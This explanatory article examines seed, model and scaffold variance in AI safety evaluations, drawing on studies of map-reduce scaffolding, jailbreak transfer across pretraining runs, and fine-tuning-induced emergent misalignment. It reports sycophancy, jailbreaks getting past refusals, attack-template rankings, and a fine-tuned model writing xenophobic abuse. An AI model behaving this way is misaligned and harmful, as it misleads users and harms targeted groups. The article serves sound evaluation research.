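- with map-reduce, which splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and combines the results in a final call

Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and had 60,112 scored responses after exclusions. Pooled over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce.

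A change that isn't statistically significant could still be large, so Gringras also tested for equivalence. A scaffold passed if the 90% confidence interval for its effect lay entirely within 2 points of zero. ReAct (−1.2 to −0.3 points) and the critic (−1.4 to −0.3 points) both passed.

That result holds for the pooled average but not for every model. The critic's effect ranged from −3.9 points for GPT-5.2 and Mistral to +3.8 for Llama 4. DeepSeek's overall score rose by only 0.6 points with the critic, but its BBQ score fell by 9.6 points and its TruthfulQA score rose by 9.7.

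Map-reduce lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points, but the size of this decline depends on the weight given to each benchmark. Scores fell by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ, barely changed on sycophancy, and rose by 8.4 on the XSTest and OR-Bench requests. With equal weights, the decline would be about 4.7 points.

Some of the decline probably comes from the test format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually leaves the answer options out of the sub-questions. When Gringras put the options back on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items, four of the five models tested recovered 40 to 91% of their losses, but Llama 4 recovered none of its 7.5-point loss.

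### A panel mean of half a point

On sycophancy, map-reduce seems to do nothing until one looks at the separate models. These are the percentages of answers that resisted the user's views:

| | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
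| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| Mean of the five | 33.9 | 34.3 | +0.5 |

Pooling all the responses gives +0.4 instead of +0.5, because GPT-5.2 has slightly fewer valid items. The changes for Opus and Llama 4 are both more than five standard errors from zero, although neither overall figure suggests any effect. Each model answered about 500 items.

The panel mean also depends heavily on which models are included. It would be +4.8 without Opus and −4.1 without Llama 4. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier summary of the study, gave average improvements of 2.1 to 2.5 points on sycophancy for all three scaffolds, using a panel with a sixth model, listed as Gemini. Gringras later excluded that model's sycophancy results because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro, and map-reduce's average improvement fell to 0.4 points.

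It isn't clear why the models moved in opposite directions. In an exploratory analysis, Gringras checked whether the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. Answers were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions mentioned them and 60.3% when they didn't. Opus's sub-questions mentioned them on half of the items and Llama 4's on a quarter, which is consistent with the models moving in opposite directions. But the models wrote the sub-questions, so the two groups of items may differ in other ways.

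Some of Opus's loss may also come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read, which count as failures. Over the three multiple-choice benchmarks combined, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 14.7 points with unreadable answers included and by 10.7 points without them.

Answer format also changes scores by different amounts for different models. In a separate experiment with 70 sycophancy items, five models scored 19.6 points higher on average when they answered in their own words than when they chose from options. The gain was 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Opus. GPT-5.2 ranked first on multiple choice, and Opus ranked first on open answers. A judge model scored the open answers and a program scored the choices, so part of the gap could come from the scoring.

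### Eighteen versions of the analysis

A specification curve tests whether a result depends on arbitrary choices in the analysis. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice, repeats the analysis for every combination, and plots the results in order of size. Gringras's main curve has 18 analyses, one for each combination of three sets of benchmarks (all four, without sycophancy, or without the XSTest and OR-Bench requests), three sets of models (all six, without Opus, or without DeepSeek) and two treatments of unreadable answers (counting them as unsafe or leaving them out).

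Each analysis gives an odds ratio, which is the number of safe responses per unsafe one with the scaffold, divided by the same figure without it. For map-reduce, all 18 odds ratios were statistically significant and fell between 0.51 and 0.73. The median was 0.62, a 38% drop in the odds of a safe response.

A broader curve covered 384 analyses that varied nine choices. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of them and showed a significant decline in 233. The critic's effect was less consistent. It lowered safety slightly in the main analysis, but about three quarters of the analyses in the broader curve showed a significant improvement.

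The curves are good evidence that map-reduce lowers the average score under any of these options, but they don't show much about whether the models agree. Each of the 18 analyses averages over at least five models and three benchmarks, so none could show that Opus and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions on sycophancy.

A specification curve also misses any error that all its analyses share. In a side experiment, a bug in the scoring code inflated the gap between two commercial scaffolds from 15 points to 48. Gringras found the bug by reading the responses.

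### A reliability of 0.251

Gringras also estimated how reliably an overall score separates safer models from less safe ones. The generalizability coefficient, $G$, is the share of the variance in models' average scores that would persist if the tester had used other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. In its standard form, with $n_s$ scaffolds and $n_b$ benchmarks,

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model×scaffold}}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model×benchmark}}}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{n_s n_b}} .$$

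The first interaction term is large if scaffolds help some models and hurt others, and the second is large if models rank differently on different benchmarks. Here $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is about 0.00069, so lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The coefficient is 0.251, so the other terms add noise with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, most of it from the benchmarks. Gringras estimates that using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, instead of four of each, would raise the coefficient to 0.51.

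The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the overall score could be anywhere from useless to very good. The estimate comes from only five models, because Gemini had no valid sycophancy results. It is also sensitive to small changes in the data, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falling to 0.00 with the excluded records restored.

The earlier summary reported a reliability of 0.000, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.752, and called separate reporting a "mathematical necessity". The revised paper makes the weaker claim that such a wide interval does not support basing a decision to release a model on one composite score. Anyone who cites the study as showing that composites have zero reliability is using the old figure.

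A low $G$ is mainly evidence about averaging over benchmarks. The relevant evidence about averaging a scaffold's effect over models is a separate test, which clearly rejects the hypothesis that each scaffold affects all the models equally (p < 10⁻⁹⁴).

### One author and a shared tool

Gringras is the study's only author and built the test pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models. Small decisions about prompts or answer formats could have favored Opus without anyone noticing. Leaving Opus out reduces map-reduce's average decline from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. Gringras asks for an independent team to replicate the study using a pipeline built with a different model.

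The scaffolds are also simpler than most commercial ones, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy items. The most important limit for averaging, though, is that each of the six models is a single checkpoint, so we can't know from these results whether a retrained Opus would lose 16.8 points again.

### Pretraining again on the same data

Developers train a chatbot in two main stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Each stage has its own seed, and most safety papers that report several training seeds vary only the post-training seed.

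Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, varied both. They started with base models that another project had trained on 25 data recipes, each a different selection and filtering of pretraining text, using three seeds per recipe. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, with different post-training seeds. This produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models, each with 1 billion parameters.

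Every model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated their non-refusal rates across prompts. With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly, so the researchers divided each correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two models' reliabilities, estimated by comparing one half of each model's responses with the other half.

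| What the two models share | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Which prompts get past a model's safety training depends much more on the pretraining run than on the post-training seed, which makes almost no difference. Changing the data as well as the pretraining run adds little. This ranking of effects held in all 25 data recipes.

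Repeating a pretraining run with the same seed doesn't reproduce the same model. One run and two repeats of it produced models with a mean correlation of only 0.844. Graphics processors introduce small random differences that the seed doesn't control, and these seem to be enough to change the model noticeably.

### The same average from different failures

Two runs can have the same unsafe rate and still fail on different prompts. Suppose that each run either always or never fails on a given prompt, that each fails on a share $p$ of the prompts, and that they both fail on a share $c$. The correlation between them is then

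$$r = \frac{c - p^2}{p(1-p)} .$$

If two runs each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, a correlation of 0.984 means that they share about 99 of those failures. At 0.811, they share 83, and each run has 17 failures that the other doesn't. Both runs have an unsafe rate of 10%, so the spread across seeds is zero, even though 117 different prompts produce an unsafe response in at least one run.

This matters to someone who uses the failures to decide what to fix, but not to someone who only needs to know how often a model fails. A developer who blocked all 100 prompts that worked on the first run would still miss 17 that worked on the second.

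The choice of the most dangerous attack is even less stable. Part of Chang and colleagues' prompt set combines harmful requests with 91 attack templates, standard texts for disguising a request. The same template was best on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training seed, but in 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining run. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on the second model in 2.2% of cases with a new post-training seed and in 25.3% with a new pretraining run. Each template has only 5 to 24 prompts, so some of these reversals are noise, but noise affects both kinds of pair.

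Different training runs still share most of their weaknesses. The researchers took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another model with the same data recipe but a different pretraining run. The second model failed on them only about 7% less often than the first. A tester who wants generally effective jailbreaks can therefore learn a lot from one checkpoint.

This overlap also limits how much extra runs can improve precision. If the correlation in the earlier formula for shared prompts is about 0.8, averaging over even a very large number of runs would remove only about a fifth of the variance from prompt noise.

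### How often each run fails

The overall failure rate follows a different pattern from the list of failures. Chang and colleagues split the variance in the 150 models' average non-refusal rates into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The data recipe hardly affects which jailbreaks work, but it has the largest estimated share here. The intervals are too wide to rank the three with certainty.

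About half the variance comes from the two kinds of training randomness, so one model's rate is a poor estimate of its recipe's average. The standard error of that estimate is 3.44 points, nearly as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the recipe means. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got a different order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

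Using three pretraining runs with one post-training seed each reduces the standard error to 1.99 points. If the split above is right, a single pretraining run would leave a standard error of about 2.7 points even with unlimited post-training seeds.

Kim and Lee, and Tagade and colleagues, started from released models and repeated only the further training. Their standard deviations across seeds are suitable for someone who will apply the method to the same base model, but they leave out whatever would change if the developer pretrained that model again. Although a company that pretrains once and post-trains many times may never need to know about this variation, a claim about a type of model or a dataset depends on it.

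All 150 models are small and come from one family, so the percentages may not apply to large commercial models. But the difference between pretraining runs also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, and with a second set of safety data. The judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which an audit of its labels corrected to 27.8%. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, and their labels also showed more agreement within a pretraining run than between runs.

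### Seeds in fine-tuning

Post-training seeds had little effect on which prompts worked in that experiment, but fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a task, can be less predictable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two datasets of ordinary instructions with no safety content. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench after each of five passes through the data.

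In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, after four passes through the same data with the same settings. A researcher comparing one model trained with a safety technique to one trained without it could easily have mistaken a nine-point difference like this for a real improvement.

The nine-point gap is between the best and worst of five models, in the most variable of 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length. If results are normally distributed, a nine-point range among five values corresponds to a standard deviation of about four points. The models also answered at a temperature of 0.7, so part of the gap comes from randomness in their choice of words.

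Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked at emergent misalignment in 12 open models, using two seeds each. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had a judge rate how aligned the copies' completions of 240 unrelated sentences were, from 0 to 10. The effect is the difference between the two copies' mean ratings:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
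|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect. Two models showed emergent misalignment under both seeds, and three showed it under only one. The paper's table lists the other seven as never showing it, though the text gives the number as six.

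The three inconsistent models are weaker evidence of instability than they appear. Their estimates are positive under both seeds, and a result just short of significance doesn't contradict one just past it. If an effect is the same under every seed and each test has a 50% chance of detecting it, exactly one of two tests will be significant half the time. The table shows that the effect varies in size, but it doesn't show that the effect is present under one seed and absent under the other.

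All five models also had a larger effect under the second seed. This could be chance, since five independent pairs of runs would all differ in the same direction one time in 16. But if the seed put the training examples in the same order for every model, it would shift all their results in the same way, and averaging over more models wouldn't remove that shift.

Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training before misalignment appears, but the last safe checkpoint also varied with the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 96.6% of the coding task, and at step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75.1%. Averaging the two would give a bad stopping rule, because at step 18 the model from the second run could already be misaligned.

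### Seeds in sampling

A new sampling seed can change individual answers a lot. Chang and colleagues cite a study by Larsen in which a model switched between refusing and complying on about a quarter of prompts, on average, across sampling seeds and temperatures. Fraser and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that was asked twice to insult Asian students. The first time, it criticized the user for asking, and the second time, it wrote xenophobic abuse.

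The average varies much less between sampling seeds than the individual answers do. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, and a model is equally likely to respond safely or unsafely to 250 of them and always responds the same way to the rest. The number of unsafe responses then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{250 \times 0.25}$, or about 8, which is 0.8 percentage points of the unsafe rate. A tester can reduce this further by running each prompt several times, which takes far less compute than training another model.

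A small spread over sampling seeds doesn't show how much a result would change if the model were retrained, so a very repeatable result may still depend on one lucky training run.

### Effects larger than the spread

Many safety results are large enough that variation between models and training runs doesn't change their direction. In Fraser and colleagues' data, ordinary fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful for every model, dataset and seed tested, so the nine-point gap is between two models that had both become more harmful. One run would have been enough to show that fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but not to measure the size of the increase or to compare two datasets.

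DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment is similar. Schreiber and Goldstein's two estimates differ by 1.36 points on the judge's scale, but the smaller one is still 3.06. In Tagade and colleagues' repair experiment, four kinds of training cut GPT-4.1's misalignment score from 0.49 to 0.08 or less. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, the five retrained models' refusal rates on toxic prompts differed by less than half a point.

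Models can also agree. Although map-reduce had opposite effects on sycophancy in different models, it lowered the TruthfulQA scores of all six models Gringras tested, by between 1 and 38 points. He also tested a chain of calls that prompted the model to check its answer rigorously for bias. This reduced all six models' accuracy on BBQ, mostly because they began to answer "unknown" when the text contained the answer. A similar chain that checked for misconceptions raised all six models' TruthfulQA scores.

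One intervention can affect all the models in a panel similarly while another affects them differently, so evidence that the models are similar enough to average has to come from the particular effect being averaged.

### Predicting a model that isn't in the panel

One simple check needs only the separate results for each model. Leave out one model, predict its change from the mean of the others, and repeat this for every model. Then compare the errors with those from predicting no change at all. These are the average errors for three of Gringras's experiments, calculated from the published changes:

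| Intervention and benchmark | Models | Mean change | Error using the mean of the others | Error predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce, sycophancy | 5 | +0.5 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| Strict bias check, BBQ | 6 | −9.7 | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| Strict misconception check, TruthfulQA | 6 | +7.5 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

For map-reduce, the panel mean is worse than no prediction, and for the other two it helps only a little. All six models lost accuracy under the bias check, but the typical error is three quarters of the mean change. In such a case, the mean indicates the direction of the effect fairly well but is a poor estimate of its size.

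A prediction interval makes the same point for a new model. If $\bar X$ is the mean change over $J$ models, $s$ the standard deviation of their changes, and $t$ the usual multiplier for a small sample, the interval is

$$\bar X \pm t\, s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{J}} .$$

The prediction interval for a new model doesn't shrink toward zero as the panel grows, unlike the margin of error for the mean, because the new model will differ from the average however well we know it. For map-reduce on sycophancy, the 95% interval is about ±39 points. For the bias check it is −9.7 ± 21 points, so we can't rule out that a seventh model would improve, even though all six got worse. Even Kim and Lee's MAPES, which beat its best competitor on all four models, has an interval from about −0.7 to +5.6.

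For the prediction interval for a new model to exclude zero, the mean change has to be about three times the standard deviation with five models, or a little over twice with 20. Few safety papers test 20 models, so most panel means can support a claim about the models tested but not a confident prediction for a new model.

The interval also relies on the next model resembling the panel, which is doubtful if the panel comes from two or three developers. A better study would apply one method to about 20 base models from many developers, with at least three training runs for each. The researchers would calculate a prediction interval from half of the developers' models and count how many of the other half's models fall inside it. The repeated runs would show how much of the spread comes from differences between models and how much from retraining. Gringras's results can't separate the two because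 they use a single checkpoint of each model.

Fraser and colleagues point out that budgets often force a choice between one run on each of five models and five runs on one model. By the variance formula given earlier, the five models are usually the better choice for a claim about models in general. Someone who has already chosen a base model and wants to know whether the next fine-tuning run will be safe learns more from five runs on that model.

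Repeating pretraining is harder. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, at about 15,000 processor-hours each, and the largest commercial models take far more. Developers who have pretrained the same large model more than once could test whether the gap between 0.984 and 0.811 persists in models of that size. Until someone does, nobody outside the companies that train large models can measure the uncertainty of a result from one pretraining run.
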